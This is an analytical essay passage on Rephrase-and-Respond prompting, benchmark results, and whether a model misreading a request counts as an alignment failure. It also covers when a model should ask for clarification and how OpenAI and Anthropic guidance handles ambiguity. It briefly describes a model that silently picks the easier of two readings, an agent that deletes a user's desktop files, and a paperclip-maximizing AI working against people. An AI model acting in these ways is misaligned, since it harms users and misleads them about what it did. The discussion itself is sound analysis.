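RaR did slightly worse than asking directly in a test with GPT-4o-mini. In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a version of RaR called "Rephrase" as a baseline for their prompt-search method. Averaged over five benchmarks, Rephrase scored 61.1, compared with 61.6 for asking directly and 63.8 for CoT.

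The low average comes from one benchmark, LIAR, where the model judges whether political statements are true. Rephrasing reduced the score there from 63.5 to 50.5. Without LIAR, the averages would be 61.2 for asking directly, 63.4 for CoT and 63.7 for rephrasing. The score may have dropped because the exact wording of a political claim can decide whether it is true, but Xiang and colleagues do not investigate this.

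On the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, rephrasing scored 79.1, compared with 72.4 for asking directly. Clarification ought to help with this sort of task, but CoT scored 77.8, so most of the gain was available without rephrasing. The "Rephrase" prompt may also have asked for a step-by-step solution, in which case its scores reflect both methods.

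By this time RaR had become a standard baseline for other prompting methods. In *ORPP*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025) used two Qwen2.5 models to compare it with their own method, which has the model write itself a suitable role to play. Their method outperformed RaR and the other baselines on several benchmarks, including hard science and math questions.

None of these comparisons used a reasoning model, and direct tests of RaR on such models seem to be rare or nonexistent. *RASPRef* (2026), which proposes another way to refine prompts, describes reasoning models as still highly sensitive to phrasing. But one of the two works it cites for this is from 2022, before such models existed, and sensitivity to phrasing would not by itself show that RaR helps.

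RaR will probably help a reasoning model less than it helped GPT-4, because a reasoning model already writes before it answers and often restates the request. RaR could still help when the model misreads a question and its reasoning doesn't correct the mistake, as with the random coin toss, but only if the rewrite happened to correct it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A fairly simple experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would write two versions of each question, one with the ambiguous phrase "even day" and one asking whether the day of the month is an even number. They would write both themselves, because a model might include part of the solution in the wording. The model being tested would then answer each version in two ways, once starting with yes or no and once stating the date first and ending with yes or no.

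If ambiguity is the main problem, the clear wording should raise accuracy even when the answer comes first. If the model needs to write the fact down, putting the answer last should help even with the ambiguous wording. If accuracy rose sharply only when the question was clear and the answer came last, that would mean the model needs both. Running all four conditions again with the question repeated word for word would measure the effect of repetition.

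The list should contain equal numbers of people born on odd and even days, so a model that always says no scores exactly 50%. With 400 people, the margin of error near that score would be about 5 percentage points, roughly half the margin with the original 105. Researchers could run the same test on a reasoning model with its reasoning turned off and then on, to see how much of RaR's benefit the training already provides.

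## Whether misunderstanding is an alignment problem, and when a model should ask

AI alignment is the effort to get AI systems to do, or at least try to do, what people want. Deng and colleagues use the word "align" several times in describing RaR, their method for helping models understand questions, but they mostly use it about wording. They introduce RaR under the heading "Aligning the Frames," and say they want to present information in a way that "aligns with the existing frame of the LLMs." This means changing the question to suit the model, whereas alignment research usually tries to change the model to suit people.

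The paper makes no argument about AI safety, and Gu does not appear to have made one about RaR elsewhere. The paper's advice to review benchmark questions for clarity could also matter for safety tests, which it doesn't discuss. If a model fails a test of a dangerous skill because it misread the question, its developers may wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

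The argument that misunderstanding is an alignment problem goes like this:

1. A model is aligned with its user when it does what the user intends.
2. A model that misreads a request does something the user did not intend.
3. Models often misread requests that look clear to the people who wrote them.
4. Models are therefore often misaligned with their users, and a method that prevents misreadings makes them better aligned.

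The evidence that models "often" misread clear requests is weaker than Deng and colleagues suggest, because some of RaR's gains probably came from the model writing out facts before answering. But even if models misread requests only occasionally, whether that is an alignment problem depends mainly on what "aligned" means.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment differently in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned, because alignment describes motives rather than knowledge or ability. Learning more about the operator would make the assistant more useful without making them more aligned.

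Christiano gives the example of an assistant who goes out to buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. He calls this behavior aligned. In philosophical terms, the assistant is trying to do "what the operator wants" under that description (*de dicto*), even though the operator doesn't want the specific thing the assistant is trying to do, which is buy apples (*de re*). By this standard, a model that misreads "even month" but does its best to answer the question it thinks the user asked is aligned but mistaken.

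Christiano gave the same definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, and described a typical bad case. An AI system might want a lot of paperclips to exist in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. Rephrasing would not help with such a system, because it could understand every request perfectly and still work against the people making the requests.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2024), who compare how people explain their intentions to each other and to language models, use almost the same term for something else. They define "AI intent alignment" as "ensuring that AI produces outcomes as intended by users," so a misreading that leads to the wrong outcome is a failure of alignment in this sense. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (Chang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also uses "alignment" broadly, and two of its three main topics are instruction understanding and intention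 reasoning.

OpenAI takes a similar view in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) includes misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals," with the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and loses all the files on it. Mistakes in carrying out a task the model has understood, such as giving the wrong dose of a medication, fall under a separate category, "execution errors." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz approves of this scheme in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025) but suggests dividing "misaligned goals," since a model can pursue the wrong goal for different reasons.

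Under OpenAI's categories, the dispute over why RaR works is also a dispute over which risk it reduces. The same wrong answer would reflect a misaligned goal if GPT-4 misread "even day," and an execution error if it understood the phrase but couldn't recall a date and classify it in one step.

The broad definition has the advantage of covering what a model does, which is what users have to live with. Someone who has lost their files gains little from hearing that the model meant well. It is also easier for researchers to check whether an outcome matches a request than to say what a language model is "trying" to do. Christiano admits this difficulty and warns against simply equating a system's motives with the objective its training optimized, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and people do not generally aim to maximize it.

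The main argument for the narrow definition is that misunderstandings and bad motives need different remedies. More capable models will probably misread fewer requests, but they won't necessarily have better motives. If one word covers both problems, people may mistake progress in comprehension for progress in safety. Judging by outcomes also gives odd results when a model misreads a question but answers correctly by luck, as GPT-3.5 could when asked about Lincoln's birth month.

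Christiano accepts that a broader definition is defensible. He prefers his own because the broader one covers many problems he considers much less urgent and likely to need completely different techniques. So the disagreement is partly about words. His definition seems more useful for judging RaR, because the experiments measure whether GPT-4 answers correctly, not its motives. RaR makes models more competent, which is valuable whether or not it counts as alignment.

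The two definitions differ less when the model can ask. Christiano writes that an aligned AI would also try to do what its operator wants when it comes to clarifying the operator's preferences. A model that misses a second meaning has made an honest mistake, but one that notices both meanings and picks the easier one without telling the user is hard to describe as trying to do what the user wants. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between these cases, but the second would be an alignment failure even on Christiano's definition.

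### Details that only the user has

Rephrasing can fix "even month" because most people would agree on what the question means. Other requests leave out something that only the user knows. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants code to retrieve the unique elements of a list but doesn't mention whether their order matters. A model could add "in their original order" to the request, but it would be guessing, and the rewritten request would look as precise as if the user had specified the order.

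Medical questions have the same problem with higher stakes. If a patient asks for a suitable drug and doesn't mention an allergy, the model can rewrite the question to ask for a drug that is safe "given any allergies," but it still doesn't know what the patient is allergic to.

Training a model specifically to rewrite questions doesn't remove this limit. *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* (2025) presents a rewriter that turns vague questions into ones that other models can answer better. Its training uses automatic criteria to judge the answers, which avoids the cost of human labels but means that the people who asked the questions don't check whether the rewrites kept their meaning.

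A rewrite may even change what the user wants. Staddon and Oprea (2025), in *Better LLM Alignment by Empowering Humans to Safely Interact with LLMs*, argue that people need help engaging critically with models, so that the models align with human intent rather than shift it. Someone who had never thought about the order of the list might read the model's version and assume they had meant that all along.

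Users can catch a wrong guess about what they meant only if they see it. One-step RaR includes the rewritten question in the reply, but with Two-step RaR the user doesn't see it unless the developer displays it.

Users may also be unable to see how a reasoning model interpreted their request. These models often restate the request while they reason, but OpenAI shows users at most a summary of the reasoning for some of its models. For those models, a visible restatement could still be useful even if it no longer improves accuracy.

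### When a question is worth the trouble

A model that always asked for clarification would be tiresome to use. According to Christiano, an aligned AI should decide whether to ask by considering how important the choice is to the operator, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be.

A simple calculation combines these three considerations. Let *p* be the probability that the model's preferred reading is correct, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and *a* the loss from asking. The average loss from guessing is (1 − *p*) × *L*, and the model should ask if this is more than *a*.

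Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's reading of a question is 80% likely to be correct, the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 and the penalty for asking is 1. The average penalty for guessing is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the model should ask. With these penalties, it should guess only if it is more than 90% confident. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3, the average penalty for guessing would be 0.6, and the model should answer without asking.

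This assumes that the user's reply resolves the ambiguity. If it did so only half the time and the model otherwise had to guess as before, the expected loss from asking would be 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as from guessing immediately. A badly chosen question can therefore have no benefit, even when the request is ambiguous.

The model can also answer and show its interpretation, as in One-step RaR. Suppose the user's loss is 0.1 from reading the restated question and 2 from correcting a wrong interpretation, which the user notices three times out of four. The average loss is 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10) = 0.9, slightly less than from asking. But if the model has done something irreversible, noticing the mistake doesn't help, and the average loss rises to 0.1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.1.

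| What the model does | Average cost if the user can correct a mistake they notice | Average cost if the mistake is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses without showing its interpretation | 2 | 2 |
| Guesses and shows its interpretation | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Asks first | 1 | 1 |

Showing the interpretation works well when a model answers a question about someone's birthday, since the user can ask again if the model misunderstood. But if a user asks the model to clean up a desktop, and it explains what it took "clean up" to mean and deletes the files in the same turn, the user sees the explanation too late to correct it.

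In practice, the hardest part is estimating *p*. A model that sees only one meaning will be almost certain of it and won't ask, however high the stakes. Deng and colleagues describe misreadings that neither the person nor the model notices, so if they are right, this is a serious problem. Christiano also recognizes that an aligned AI may misjudge when to interrupt and so fail to ask a question it should have asked.

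A model could rephrase a request several times independently and, if the versions disagree, ask the user what they meant. GPT-4 interpreted "even month" differently in different attempts, so this check might have exposed the ambiguity. It would not expose a misreading that the model makes every time.

### A test with missing details

Richter and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, tested how missing details affect the performance of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B, an open model, on math problems, medical questions and programming tasks. The largest drop they report, compared with complete prompts, was 95.3%, which shouldn't be taken as typical.

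Existing methods for optimizing prompts recovered little of the loss. This is unsurprising, because an instruction for a whole task can include an assumption that applies to most of the questions, but it can't include details such as one patient's allergies. RaR can't supply those details either.

The researchers' own method, AGOPS, produces a guideline listing the details that users should include. It works by simulation:

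1. A language model plays the user. It receives an incomplete question, a draft guideline and the correct answer, and writes a fuller prompt.
2. Another model tries to solve the problem from that prompt alone.
3. An optimizer revises the guideline based on the results, and the process repeats.

One resulting guideline for programming tasks is for users to list the function names, give the parameters in order, state whether the function changes its inputs, and add one to three examples. Prompts written with such guidelines improved performance by 15.5% to 81.7% on average.

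These gains may be larger than real users would see. The simulated user has the correct answer and could leak part of it into the prompt, much as some of GPT-4's rewrites under RaR contained part of the solution. Richter and colleagues tried to prevent this by measuring how much of the answer's text appeared in the prompt, ignoring text already in the question, and rejecting prompts with too much overlap. If an answer contained 200 short character sequences that were not in the question and the prompt repeated 30 of them, the overlap would be 15%.

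They acknowledge that this measure misses paraphrased answers, so they also told the model not to paraphrase and rejected prompts with phrases such as "The final answer is." Some hints may still have got through. Real users also may not know every detail that the simulated user could infer from the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers put the guidelines into the model's instructions so that it could ask for missing information. After ten turns of conversation, the share of incomplete programming tasks that the model solved with its first program rose by about 33 percentage points. Accuracy on incomplete math problems rose by about 14 points.

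Asking can therefore recover a lot of missing information. But the guidelines already specified what kinds of detail to look for, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have noticed the gaps without them. Richter and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models are still poor at recognizing incomplete requests and asking for more information. Ten turns is also a lot for someone who wants a short program. Some of the details, such as exact function names, probably matter more for passing a benchmark's automated tests than they would to a person.

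GPT-4.1-mini was no longer recent when the study came out in July 2026, and OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT in February. Newer models may be better at noticing what a request leaves out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate." This fits the calculation above, since an assumption matters only if a different one would change what the model should do. But "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide when a question is worth interrupting the user.

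OpenAI also handles some ambiguity with default instructions. A request for code, for instance, may not make clear whether the user wants a detailed explanation or just a program that runs. OpenAI argues that working this out from general principles each time would be impractical and make the model less predictable, so it sets defaults that users and developers can override. Similarly, if a model can't tell whether a message is a follow-up or a change of subject, it should lean toward assuming that the earlier conversation is still relevant.

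Sometimes a model has no human user to ask. Developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, which may require output in a precise format, and the model can't tell whether there is a separate human user. A clarifying question could go unread or cause the software to fail. Asking may then do much more harm than briefly annoying someone, and the model's best option may be to proceed with a sensible default.

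In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or deleting files. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an agent should stay within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones. These rules don't help the model understand a request, but they reduce the harm when it misunderstands one.

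OpenAI has also made some interpretations easier to correct. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking can present a plan at the start of its response, and users can redirect it while it is still working. The plan is similar to a restated question, except that the user can step in before the work is finished. OpenAI promotes the model as needing "less back and forth," so it evidently sees extra questions as a burden on users.

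The company updated the Model Spec again in August 2026, clarifying, among other changes, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is a closely related problem, because a model that silently corrects a false premise also answers a different question from the one the user asked.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. In the post *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that it generally prefers broad principles to rules followed mechanically, because rules can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated. It accepts that rules make behavior more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps them for some high-stakes cases.

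For ambiguous requests, this approach would favor judging each case over following a fixed rule such as "always ask before deleting a file." That should avoid many pointless questions. But judgment helps only if the model suspects it may have misunderstood. A fixed rule would protect the user's files even when the model was confident in a misreading.
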